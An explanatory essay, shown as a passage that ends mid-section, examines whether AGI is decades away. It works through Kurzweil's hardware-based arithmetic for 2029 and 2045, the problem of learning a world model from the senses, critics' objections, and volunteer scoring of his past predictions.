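# Is AGI decades away? Kurzweil's dates and the difficulty of learning a world model from the senses

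## The dispute and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical kind of AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive work. Researchers disagree widely about when it will arrive. The American inventor and author Ray Kurzweil has predicted since 1999 that AI will reach human level by 2029, and since 2005 that a "singularity", a period of change too fast to foresee, will follow in 2045. He gets these dates mostly by extending a long trend in the price of computation. Critics reply that AGI is decades away. A small child learns how objects move, fall and go out of sight by looking at them and handling them. Nobody knows how to build a machine that does the same starting from almost nothing, and the critics hold that this is the hard part of human-like cognition. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether AGI requires more computing power or a new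 idea.

Kurzweil uses "singularity" to mean people merging with AI and becoming much smarter. He borrowed the word from physics, where nobody can see what goes on inside a singularity. In a 2025 interview, he said people would become a million times smarter (TWiT, *Intelligent Machines 851 Transcript*, 2025). In a January 2026 interview, he predicted at least a thousandfold gain within ten years, well before 2045 (quoted in TeamDay, *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*). Both versions need a wireless link between brains and computers as well as very capable AI. The 2045 prediction could therefore fail even if the 2029 one came true, and the argument about how machines learn bears mainly on the 2029 prediction.

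### Three meanings of AGI

Kurzweil has attached at least three different tests to the year 2029.

In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both out of sight, and tries to tell which is which. Kurzweil named passing it as his milestone for 2029 in the Lex Fridman Podcast's 2022 episode *Ray Kurzweil*. He concedes that the test is poorly defined. Some people already count current language models (systems that learn from huge amounts of text, like the ones behind ChatGPT) as passing it, and he expected about five years of argument between the first such claims and general agreement. He also points out that a machine that compares two books in 40 seconds would have to hide its speed to be taken for human.

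A broader test is whether a machine can do everything a person can do. In Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), Kurzweil gave this test and the Turing test the same date in one sentence, as though a machine that passed the first would more or less have passed the second. Taken literally, "everything" includes physical tasks such as changing a nappy, but most people who use the term mean cognitive work only.

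Kurzweil now prefers the most demanding definition of AGI, one that no human would meet. He told TWiT's hosts that AGI will do what an expert in every field can do, all at once. Lifeboat Foundation's *The Singularity Countdown*, a summary of a later interview, adds that the system must combine insights across thousands of fields, and that passing a Turing test only puts a machine level with an ordinary person.

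People who agree about what machines can do can still give dates years apart, depending on which of these definitions they choose. In March 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had already arrived. *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* (Kahn, 2026) reported that recent research papers said it had not. No definition is widely enough accepted to settle the matter. In January 2026 Kurzweil had compared his own date with 2026, the date he attributed to Elon Musk. He expected systems in 2026 to remind people of AGI without convincing them, and he expected general acceptance by 2029. That three-year gap reflects both a forecast about technology and a view about how much proof people will want.

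Yann LeCun would drop the term AGI. He shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, ran AI research at Meta, and left in late 2025 to start AMI Labs. According to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*, he said in February 2026 that people are extremely specialised and only seem general to themselves because they can only imagine problems they can understand. He still talks about "human-level" intelligence and when it might come, so his objection affects the label more than the dispute.

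### A world model, and a ball behind a screen

LeCun's company is trying to build world models, which are internal models that predict how a situation will change and how an action would change it. The idea goes back at least to 1943, when Kenneth Craik proposed that animals carry "working models" of their surroundings and test actions on them before acting for real. The term now covers very different systems. In *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026) finds no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict. The team proposes defining it as a compressed model of how the physical world changes from one state to another, built with limited computing resources.

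The core of it is one expression:

p(next state | state, action)

This is the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and the learner's action. The "state" is everything about the situation that affects what happens next. The learner never sees the state directly. It gets observations, such as camera images, that show only part of the state. So it also has to estimate the state and update that estimate as new observations come in.

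Suppose a ball rolls across a floor from left to right at 40 centimetres per second and disappears behind a screen 60 centimetres wide. When and where will it come out? The state here is the ball's position and speed. Say that friction takes 10 centimetres per second off its speed every second. After *t* seconds behind the screen the ball has travelled 40*t* − 5*t*² centimetres. A world model can get there in small steps, feeding each predicted state back in to get the next one:

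| Seconds behind the screen | Distance travelled (cm) | Speed (cm per second) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 18.75 | 35 |
| 1 | 35 | 30 |
| 1.5 | 48.75 | 25 |
| 2 | 60 | 20 |

The ball reappears at the right-hand edge after two seconds, at half its original speed. With no friction it would take 1.5 seconds. If friction slowed the ball by more than about 13 centimetres per second each second, it would stop behind the screen.

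During those two seconds, the image shows only a screen and a floor and doesn't change. A system that predicted the next image from the current one alone would predict the same image forever, so to do better it has to keep track of something the image doesn't show.

A learner also has to handle uncertainty. If it thinks the friction is between 0 and 10, it should expect the ball to reappear between 1.5 and 2 seconds after vanishing. If the ball has not reappeared by 1.8 seconds, the learner can rule out the smoother floors. If the ball is still missing at 3 seconds, something in the learner's model is wrong, and perhaps there is an obstacle behind the screen.

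The formula includes an "action" because what happens next can depend on what the learner does. If the learner lifts the screen after one second, it should find the ball 35 centimetres along. If it slides a brick into the ball's path beforehand, it should expect no ball at the far edge. Planning consists largely of predicting the results of possible actions and choosing the action with the best result.

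An engineer could program all of this physics in a few lines. In IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes roughly this complaint about the current excitement over world models, saying that AI has used them since the 1950s. The open problem is getting a machine to learn such a model by itself from images, without being told that there is a ball, that things continue to exist when out of sight, or that speed is worth tracking.

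Researchers disagree about what the machine should predict. LeCun wants it to predict a compressed representation of what comes next (latent prediction). For the ball, that might be its position and speed, without the grain of the floorboards. He argues that reconstructing every pixel wastes capacity on irrelevant detail. The Shanghai team agrees that perfect pixels are the wrong goal, but sees reconstruction as a useful check on what the compression has discarded. The team also warns that a video generator can produce strikingly realistic futures and still be an unreliable guide to action, because it loses track of hidden objects or of cause and effect.

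### What a learner starts with, and what it learns from

A blank-slate learner starts with a general learning method and no built-in knowledge of the world. When it watches the ball, it receives a changing grid of brightness values and adjusts itself when its predictions are wrong. It has to discover that the scene contains objects. A learner with built-in structure starts with some of this knowledge. It might be designed, or have evolved, to divide scenes into objects and assume that objects persist, which would leave only the friction to learn.

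"Blank slate" is better read as one end of a scale, since no learner is completely blank. Even the simplest neural network has an architecture and a learning rule that somebody chose, and those choices make some things easier to learn than others.

Learning from the senses means getting a world model from sight, sound, touch and action. Learning from text means getting it from what people have written, and the writers have already done much of the work. Someone who writes that a ball rolls at 40 centimetres per second behind a 60-centimetre screen has picked out the ball, measured it and left out everything irrelevant. A system that has never seen a ball can work out the rest with algebra. Whether such a system has a world model is in dispute. The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* argues that, rather than world models, language models more likely learn "bags of heuristics" for predicting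 words, which give them a superficial grasp of reality.

These two distinctions are independent. A language model starts fairly blank and learns from text. A warehouse robot with hand-written physics starts with a good deal of knowledge and takes its readings from cameras. LeCun cares about a learner that starts with little and learns from the senses, as he thinks children do. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reported his July 2026 version of this view, that children learn about gravity and motion by watching, with no labels. LeCun considers learning from the senses harder than learning from text because data from cameras and other sensors is messier and less predictable than language.

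Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) contrasts a teenager, who learns to drive in about 20 hours, with self-driving systems that needed millions or billions of labelled examples and still drove less reliably. But the teenager has already spent about sixteen years watching things move and bumping into them, on top of whatever was innate. LeCun's example is decent evidence that a good world model makes new skills quicker to learn, but it doesn't show how the teenager acquired that model or how much of it was learned.

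### The argument that AGI is decades away

With these terms in place, the case against Kurzweil's 2029 can be put as four premises:

1. AGI needs a world model comparable to a person's.
2. Such a model must be learned from the senses, by a learner that starts with little.
3. No present method does this, and faster hardware does not supply one.
4. Finding a method will take decades.

The conclusion needs all four. It is surprisingly hard to find one well-known person who holds them all.

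LeCun comes close to accepting the first three premises. He told an audience in February 2026 that systems approaching human-level intelligence must understand the world intuitively, as babies learn to, that training on text alone is not enough, and that no robot can yet do what a cat can. In Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026), he calls for new paradigms and describes better language models as a slow way forward. If anything, he goes further than the first premise, since in a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* he lists memory, planning and reasoning alongside a world model learned from sensory input.

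LeCun, the most prominent advocate of learning from the senses, accepts the argument's first three premises but disagrees with the fourth. At a panel held when o3 was OpenAI's newest model, he said that AGI was several years off but not decades away, The Decoder reported. In 2026 he was still saying "years", and that it would not happen within the next year. He has a stake in the answer, since AMI Labs has raised $1.03 billion on the premise that the problem will be solved.

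Some dates that far out come from Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has published dated predictions since 2018 and scores them publicly every year. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, from mid-2026, he kept his earlier estimates that no robot will seem as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048, and that none will understand the existence of humans as a six-year-old does until 2050 at the earliest. Because these are the earliest dates he considers likely, he may expect both much later. The predictions are also about robots, so someone who defines AGI as a system that does expert desk work could accept them and still expect AGI in 2029.

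The first premise therefore depends heavily on the definition. A machine can perhaps pass a Turing test by talking about balls the way people do, but matching experts in every field would take more than talk if the fields include surgery. The relevant evidence is how well systems with little or no sensory training do cognitive work, and whether their failures cluster where physical understanding matters. The Gradient essay predicts that they will, arguing that many problems cannot be turned into symbol manipulation.

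The second premise contains two claims, and either could be false on its own. If text carries enough information about the world, the senses are optional. If infants have a lot of built-in structure, people don't start with little, and engineers might reasonably build some structure in too. Evidence on this comes from studies of infants and from experiments that train networks on recordings from cameras worn by young children.

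Tests of video models and robots bear most directly on the third premise, and the ball behind the screen is a simple example of what they look for. Estimates of data and computation also matter, because a method that fails today might only lack computing power, which faster hardware could supply. Wellesley College's *AI Learning Efficiency* argues instead that the missing breakthroughs will not come from spending more on larger language models, and that efficient learning, once found, would not need larger data centres. Kurzweil regards computation as necessary but does not claim that it is sufficient. He counts software improvements as a second source of progress and expects them to continue.

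The fourth premise is the hardest to support, because nobody can measure how far off an idea is before someone has it. The only evidence is indirect, from how earlier predictions of this kind turned out and what forecasters now think. Not knowing the method widens the range of possible dates in both directions, so it doesn't favour a late date, and the idea may already be in print. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, gives an example from his own predictions. On the first day of 2018 he predicted that the next big thing in AI would emerge no earlier than 2023, and that its key paper had already been written. He was right on both counts. The paper, which introduced the design behind today's language models, had come out six months before, but he had no idea that it would lead to them.

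## How Kurzweil and other singularity proponents reached their dates

Kurzweil's two dates, 2029 and 2045, come from one calculation. He plots how much computation $1,000 buys each year, estimates how much a human brain performs, and finds the year in which the two match. He gets 2029 by adding time for the software, and 2045 by following the price curve further, to the point where the computers made in a single year have far more capacity than all human brains combined. Anyone can check the hardware arithmetic, but the time for software is closer to a guess, and it depends on whether anyone finds a way for machines to learn as children do.

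### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001) argues in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that technology speeds up its own development. Engineers use today's computers to design better ones, and success attracts money, which speeds up development further. Progress from any single method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, follows an S-shaped curve, starting slowly, growing rapidly and then levelling off. Kurzweil claims that another method then takes over and overall growth continues.

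Kurzweil's main evidence is a chart of 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers, showing how many calculations per second (cps) $1,000 bought on each, adjusted for inflation. The machines belong to five successive technologies, starting with the electromechanical calculators used in the 1890 US census. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, describes only the fifth technology. By Kurzweil's figures, computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

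He explains the pattern with a small model. Let V be computing power per dollar and W the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers:

V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V

Power rises with knowledge, and knowledge builds up in proportion to power. W therefore grows in proportion to its own size, which is ordinary exponential growth. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, the growth rate itself rises, and Kurzweil calls the result "double" exponential growth. (The solution he writes down contains a slip, because it simplifies to an exponent in t², but the curve he fits to the data really is a double exponential.) That curve is:

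log₁₀(cps per $1,000) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

It implies a doubling time of about four years in 1900, a little over a year in 2000 and eight months in 2045.

The century-long fall in the price of computation is good evidence that a limit on one kind of chip need not end the trend. Kurzweil's model is much weaker because it has no term for how hard the next improvement is to find. If each improvement takes more knowledge than the last, growth can slow even while knowledge accumulates. In *The Singularity Is Near Appendix*, Kurzweil also extends the law well beyond computers, to knowledge of human intelligence, which he calls a primary source of the software. Nobody has charted the growth of that knowledge the way the 49 data points chart the growth of computation.

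### The speed of a brain

In 2001 Kurzweil estimated the brain's speed from the number of its connections. He assumed 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second at every connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second.

Four years later, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil used a different method. He started with parts of the nervous system that engineers had already imitated in software and scaled up from each part to the whole brain.

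Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made the best-known of these estimates. One layer of the retina detects edges and motion in about a million small regions of the image, roughly ten times a second. Moravec's experience with robot vision suggested that a computer needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the layer would take a billion instructions per second. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the neurons in that layer, and scaling up by weight gives roughly 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain.

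Lloyd Watts, who builds software models of hearing, needed 10¹¹ cps to locate sounds as well as people do. The brain regions that do this hold at least 0.1% of the brain's neurons, which again gives an estimate of about 10¹⁴ cps for the whole brain. A simulation of part of the cerebellum at the University of Texas used about 10,000 cps per neuron, or 10¹⁵ cps for a brain of 100 billion neurons.

Kurzweil rounds up to 10¹⁶ to be cautious. He also gives 10¹⁹ as an upper bound, for a simulation detailed enough to copy a particular person's neurons and their connections.

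His working figure still looks reasonable in light of later research. In a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Joe Carlsmith surveyed several methods of estimating the computing power needed. He thought 10¹⁵ FLOP per second (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation) was more likely than not to be enough to match the brain at its tasks, given the right software. He put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ below 10%.

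The agreement among the estimates in Kurzweil's book is less impressive than he makes it sound. They all start from the retina, hearing or the cerebellum, because engineers could imitate those parts, and they all assume that the rest of the brain works at a similar rate. They also measure only the computation needed to run an ability once somebody has worked out the program, leaving out the computation needed to learn it.

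### From cheap hardware to 2029

With a brain speed chosen, one formula gives the date at which $1,000 buys that much computation:

crossing year = start year + doubling time × log₂(brain speed ÷ starting speed)

The logarithm gives the number of doublings. Kurzweil estimated that a $1,000 computer performed a little over 10⁹ cps in 2005. Reaching 10¹⁶ cps requires a ten-millionfold increase, or about 23 doublings. Computers would reach that speed in 2028 if each doubling takes one year, or in 2040 if each takes eighteen months. The table lists the dates for the other brain speeds, calculated the same way.

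| Brain speed (cps) | Who uses it | Year at 12 months per doubling | Year at 18 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | Moravec, Watts | 2022 | 2030 |
| 10¹⁵ | Cerebellum simulation, Carlsmith | 2025 | 2035 |
| 10¹⁶ | Kurzweil's working figure | 2028 | 2040 |
| 10¹⁹ | Kurzweil's upper bound | 2038 | 2055 |

Kurzweil's chart reaches 10¹⁶ by 2025, which requires a doubling about every ten months. He brings the date forward to "around 2020" with two shortcuts. Chips built for one repetitive job could improve value for money a thousandfold, and idle computers on the internet could add another factor of 100 to 1,000. The software, he writes, "will take about a decade longer," which puts it close to his date of 2029.

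Kurzweil had already given the 2029 date in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, so his 2005 calculation is better read as support for an existing date.

Small changes in the assumed doubling time can shift the predicted date by years. Kurzweil says that if his brain estimate were a thousand times too low, the Singularity would arrive only about eight years later. A factor of a thousand is ten doublings, so he is assuming one every nine or ten months. If each doubling took eighteen months, the same error would delay the Singularity by fifteen years.

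Later prices look closer to the slower column. David Honigmann, reviewing Kurzweil's 2024 book for *The Spectator*, reported that a dollar bought about 12 million computations per second in 2005 and about 48 billion when he wrote. That is a 4,000-fold increase, or twelve doublings in roughly nineteen years. If that pace held, $1,000 would buy Moravec's 10¹⁴ cps in about 2026 and 10¹⁶ cps in about 2036.

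A laboratory with a large budget could own a computer as fast as a brain before any of these years. A million dollars buys that speed ten doublings before a thousand dollars does, and Kurzweil expected supercomputers to reach 10¹⁶ calculations per second early in the 2010s. The $1,000 threshold is a sensible marker for when many researchers can afford to experiment at that scale.

### From 2029 to 2045

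The later date compares machines with everybody at once. In *The Singularity Is Near* it takes four steps:

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ cps.
2. The world will spend about $1 trillion a year on computation. That is a billion lots of $1,000, so each year adds at least 10²⁶ cps of new capacity.
3. Ten billion human brains at 10¹⁶ cps each also come to 10²⁶.
4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ cps. A year's new computers will then have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

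Kurzweil therefore expects machines to match humanity's intelligence in the early 2030s. He doesn't count this as the Singularity, because human intelligence will not yet have expanded profoundly. He sets the Singularity in 2045, when he expects machines to have a billion times humanity's intelligence, an expansion he judges profound enough.

The calculation would work as well with a millionfold excess as with a billionfold one, and the date would then be years earlier. The research group AI Impacts reconstructed the argument, with page references, in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* and concluded that the date appears to rest largely on extrapolating hardware, together with a guess about how much machine computation would greatly disrupt society.

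The fourth step also assumes a very steep fall in the price of computing. The computing power that $1,000 buys would have to grow from 10¹⁷ in the early 2030s to 10²⁶ in the mid-2040s, which takes 30 doublings in about thirteen years, or one every five months. Elsewhere in the same chapter, Kurzweil says $1,000 will match about a thousand brains by 2030, which is 10¹⁹, a hundred times his other figure. Even starting from 10¹⁹, computing power per dollar would have to double every eight months. If it doubled once a year, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ in about 2053, and if it doubled every eighteen months, in about 2065. The 2045 date therefore requires the trend to keep accelerating, which the 2029 date does not.

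### Where the software was to come from

In 2001 Kurzweil called the hardware "necessary but not sufficient", and in Edge's *The Singularity* he conceded that people doubted the software more than the hardware. He favoured solving the software problem by copying the brain.

The copying would begin with a frozen brain, which researchers would slice very thinly and image layer by layer to record every neuron and connection. Meanwhile, scanners that work from outside the skull would improve. Eventually, billions of robots the size of blood cells would travel through the brain's capillaries and record it from inside. In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil predicted that these robots would be practical by 2030, but he expected the software in 2029, so he presumably thought that coarser scans would reveal enough. In 2010, by his own account, he claimed only that researchers would understand the brain's basic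 principles within two decades.

The essay also describes a second route, to which Kurzweil gave less weight. Computers would learn to read, work through the world's books and journals, and later gather knowledge from the web and the physical world. Today's language models look much more like this than like a scanned brain. Kurzweil was right to consider more than one route, but his argument for a ten-year software delay concerned the first, which the AI industry mostly did not pursue.

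Kurzweil used the size of the genome to argue that copying the brain was manageable. The human genome holds about 800 million bytes of data, much of it repetitive. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) quotes his estimate that compression reduces this to about 50 million bytes. The inherited instructions for building a brain must fit within that, so the brain's starting design should be no larger than an ordinary piece of commercial software.

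His figure has varied. He earlier put it at 23 million bytes in Edge's *One Half an Argument*, remarking that this was less than Microsoft Word. A passage from the 2005 book, reproduced in Alan Thompson's *Responses to contrarianism in AI*, gives 30 to 100 million. The differences hardly affect the argument. By his estimate, describing the adult brain's connections takes about a million times more information than the genome contains. He explains the gap by saying that genes specify processes that begin with random wiring and then organise themselves.

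Both sides agreed that nobody could read the brain's design off the genome, and that researchers would have to study brains. They disagreed about whether a small genome means a simple brain. As a limit on inherited information Kurzweil's point is sound, with the proviso that genes do their work inside cells whose chemistry supplies a good deal that the byte count leaves out. (The neuroscientist Anthony Zador later drew on the same mismatch between genome and wiring to argue about what animals are born knowing.)

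The problem with Kurzweil's argument is that he infers the time needed to find the design from its size. There are more than 10 to the power of 100 million possible programs of 50 million bytes, and knowing that the right one is short helps little in finding it. The genome shows that a compact learner can exist, which is encouraging for people who want to build one, but it doesn't help predict when they will succeed. The biologist P. Z. Myers made the same complaint in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* (2010), writing that he did not care whether the forecast was for one decade or two, because Kurzweil had given no reason for any particular date beyond exponential growth.

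### Allen's complexity brake

Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft and later funded a large brain-research institute, set out the fullest version of the software objection in an October 2011 essay for *Technology Review*, written with the computer scientist Mark Greaves. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* breaks the argument into steps. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. The software must come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from some way of duplicating brains, or from building an equivalent from scratch. Allen thought a detailed understanding unlikely by 2045, because brain science still understood very little and would have to speed up massively.

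Allen also gave a reason to expect progress to slow. As scientists go deeper into a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories to make the next advance. Allen called this the "complexity brake". Kurzweil's model omits this effect because it has no term for how hard the next improvement is.

In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen had borrowed the title of his 2005 book but cited only the 2001 essay and apparently not read the book. He argued that the brain repeats the same patterns of circuitry, so researchers need not work out each part separately, and again cited the genome as a limit on the complexity of the brain's design. He also denied that software lags behind hardware, citing a planning problem that computers solved about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000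 and better algorithms for a factor of 43,000.

That example answers the claim that software hardly improves. But researchers already had a slow way of solving the planning problem in 1988, and they knew exactly what a solution looked like. The objection about learning from the senses is that researchers don't have even a slow method to speed up. Kurzweil's evidence shows that software can improve quickly once somebody has the basic method, but it doesn't show when somebody will find that method.

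Allen's argument also has a gap, because the complexity brake applies most directly to neuroscience. AI researchers may not need a full account of how brains think, just as aeronautical engineers did not need one of how birds fly. Allen did list building from scratch as a possibility, and that is roughly what has happened since. Researchers design a fairly simple network, and training fills in the details that nobody understands. The brake would still matter if human-like learning depended on some fact about brains that neuroscientists have yet to discover.

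### Other proponents

Kurzweil was not the first to predict a singularity, and most of the others argued differently.

The mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. jefftk (2026), in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, points out that most people cite Good's paper only for the paragraph containing this argument. In the paper's first sentence, Good makes the stranger claim that human survival depends on building the machine early.

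The science fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge popularised the idea of the singularity in a 1993 paper for a NASA symposium. SelfAwarePatterns' *Is the singularity right around the corner?* (2019) quotes his forecast of greater-than-human intelligence "within 30 years", and Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* gives his range as 2005 to 2030. Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the mathematical theory of machine learning, had worked out a numerical version of the idea in 1985. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, gave his forecast at a conference in 2024.

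| Proponent | Date | What arrives | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good (1965) | Before 2000, more likely than not | A machine far better than any person at all intellectual work | Machines that design better machines |
| Solomonoff (1985) | A finite time after machines match the whole computer-science community | An "infinity point" | Machine researchers shorten each successive doubling of computing power |
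| Vinge (1993) | 2005 to 2030 | Greater-than-human intelligence and the end of the human era | Better hardware, then runaway self-improvement |
| Moravec (1997) | The 2020s | Cheap computers as fast as a brain | The retina estimate and the price of computing |
| Kurzweil (2005) | 2029 and 2045 | A machine that passes the Turing test, then the merger of people with AI | The price of computing, ten years for software, then a billionfold excess |
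| Goertzel (2024) | 2027 to 2032 | Human-level AGI, with superhuman AI perhaps a few years later | Recent progress in AI, then self-improvement |

Solomonoff, Good and Vinge rely on machines that improve themselves. Their argument is about how fast progress would be after the first sufficiently able machine exists, and it can't be used to estimate when that machine will arrive. They usually based that date on a general feeling about the pace of computing. Moravec and Kurzweil instead estimate it by comparing computers with brains.

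Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks this method cannot work. In his 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he argues that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that one can infer very little about how much an AI system needs from how much a brain uses. A machine as fast as a brain may do nothing interesting with bad algorithms, and a much slower machine might be enough with very good ones.

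If he is right, the crossing year is not a forecast, but his objection supports the people who say "decades" no more than it supports Kurzweil.

Moravec gave a partial answer in a 1997 passage that Kurzweil reprints. For decades AI researchers had worked with computers that could barely match an insect. Then the computing power available to a single AI program rose from 30 million instructions per second in 1994 to 500 million in 1998, and methods that had looked hopeless began to work. With faster hardware, researchers can try more ideas and find out which old ones lacked only computing power. This is a good reason to expect progress as computation gets cheaper, but a much weaker reason to expect success in the year when a computer's speed matches a brain's.

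### Quiggin's knife-edge

The economist John Quiggin doubted that faster computers would change the world as much as Kurzweil expected, even if the price trend held. He reviewed *The Singularity Is Near* when it came out, in a blog post (John Q, 2005, *Singularity draft review*). He thought Kurzweil's appeal to Moore's law was the only part worth taking seriously. He saw technology slowing down outside computing, and his example was that the average American spent more time travelling by car to work and the shops than a generation earlier.

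Quiggin's main argument uses the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly people respond to a change in price. If the price of computation halves and people use more than twice as much, total spending on it rises, and a growing share of the economy grows at the speed of Moore's law. If they use less than twice as much, computing's share of the economy shrinks, and computation becomes almost free while everything else carries on as before. Familiar, steady growth requires an elasticity very close to one, which Quiggin calls a knife-edge.

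He gives one reason the economy might stay balanced on it. Some problems, such as weather forecasting, need exponentially more computation for each equal step of improvement. On these problems, exponentially improving hardware produces only steady progress. If learning to act in the physical world is like this, Kurzweil's price curve could continue as predicted while robots improved slowly.

Quiggin (2026), in *The Singularity has been postponed*, republished the review in October 2026 under the subtitle "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away". The subtitle is a joke with no calculation behind it. The elasticity argument can't supply one, because it concerns how cheap computation affects an economy, not when a machine will match a person, so it bears more on Kurzweil's 2045 date than on his 2029 date. Quiggin posted the review again in November with new remarks. In *The singularity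 and the knife-edge* (2026), he writes that super-intelligent agents, if they become real, would make AI grow fast enough to take over the economy. Otherwise, AI would transform coding and mathematics but leave many other activities largely alone. He finds the second outcome a bit more plausible but adds that nobody can tell for sure.

### Kurzweil's position since 2024

Kurzweil has kept both dates. When O'Keefe (2013), in *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?*, asked him when anyone would build a working artificial brain, he replied that he had consistently said 2029. In the introduction to his latest book, *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he again puts the Singularity at around 2045, based on long-term trends. He adds that "singularity" is a metaphor, since he expects change to become too fast for people to understand with their present minds, but not infinitely fast. He thinks people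 will enhance their minds quickly enough to keep up.

Kurzweil's predicted gain in intelligence has varied more than his predicted date. His 2005 book gives both an expansion "by a factor of trillions" and the billionfold gain from which he derived 2045. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes the billionfold figure, but in a 2025 interview he predicted a millionfold gain. It is therefore unclear how large a gain would count as the Singularity in 2045.

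Kurzweil's condition that people merge with the machines makes his claim easier to test. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, used it against company heads who had begun to say that the singularity was already here. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he takes the condition from an interview Kurzweil gave to *TIME* and points out that people have clearly not merged with machines.

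Kurzweil has made 2029 harder to achieve by requiring AGI to match experts in every field, whereas his 2005 calculation was for hardware that could run the functions of one brain. He would probably answer that a machine able to match one person would soon match every expert. He argued in 2001 that computers can copy knowledge to one another in seconds, so a machine that reached human level would "necessarily soar past it". That argument applies to knowledge already in a computer, but it won't apply to what a child learns from looking and touching until some machine has learned that too.

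## How earlier predictions turned out

Nobody can check Kurzweil's 2029 date yet, but the dates for hundreds of his smaller predictions have passed. He says 86% of those for 2009 were right. Two groups of volunteers who marked the same predictions put the figure at 42% and 30%, and volunteers who marked his predictions for 2019 put it at 24%. Much of the gap comes from how generously people read his wording. Other people's dates for human-level AI have looked little better than guesses, and some confident sceptics have also been badly wrong.

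### Kurzweil marks himself

The 86% comes from Kurzweil's *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010). He went through 147 predictions for 2009 from his 1999 book and marked 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. "Essentially correct" meant that he expected the prediction to come true within the next year or two. If those 12 are not counted as correct, his score is 78%.

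Kurzweil allows himself the extra time because the book gave its predictions by decade, and because his critics usually say he is wrong by decades or centuries. That is a fair reply to somebody who thinks a technology will never arrive, but it is less useful to somebody who wants to know when it will.

Kurzweil would allow the same leeway for his 2029 prediction. In a film he made, an AI character called Ramona fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes it in 2033. He concedes that in that case he would lose a bet on the date, but says his vision of the future would still be "essentially correct".

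### Volunteers mark the same book

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wanted people other than Kurzweil to score the book's predictions for 2009. In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), he split them into 172 statements and asked volunteers to mark each one as true, weakly true, impossible to decide, weakly false or false. Eighteen people signed up through the forum LessWrong and a Reddit page about futurology, and nine of them returned their marks. A second group, recruited through a volunteering site called Youtopia, marked the same list more harshly.

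In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for the book's predictions about 2019. The results were much worse, according to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*

| Who marked | Year predicted | Statements | Judgements made | True or weakly true | Undecided | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 531 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 171 | 204 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
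| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 3,078 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

The volunteers marked 52% of Kurzweil's statements about 2019 flatly false. Many of these were about virtual reality. He had expected phone calls to include three-dimensional images projected into the eyes, and an artificial sense of touch that was "widely available and fully convincing". His two most accurate predictions were that an underclass would still exist and that privacy would remain a major political issue despite near-unbreakable encryption.

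Some of the fall in accuracy between 2009 and 2019 may come from a change in the rules. *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details* explains that Armstrong gave Kurzweil two years' grace on the earlier test, so anything true by 2011 counted. *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* gave none and told volunteers to ignore the pandemic that began shortly afterwards, which hurt his predictions about remote learning. One reader objected that these would have been wrong in 2020 as well, because Kurzweil had predicted that remote learning would be the norm, and schools had adopted it as an emergency measure. His prediction of three-dimensional phone calls would still have been wrong a year or two later.

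### What counts as a hit

Kurzweil and Armstrong disagree about the predictions for 2009 mainly because they differ over what the predictions meant. Both allowed a grace period of about two years, so the grace period explains little of the disagreement.

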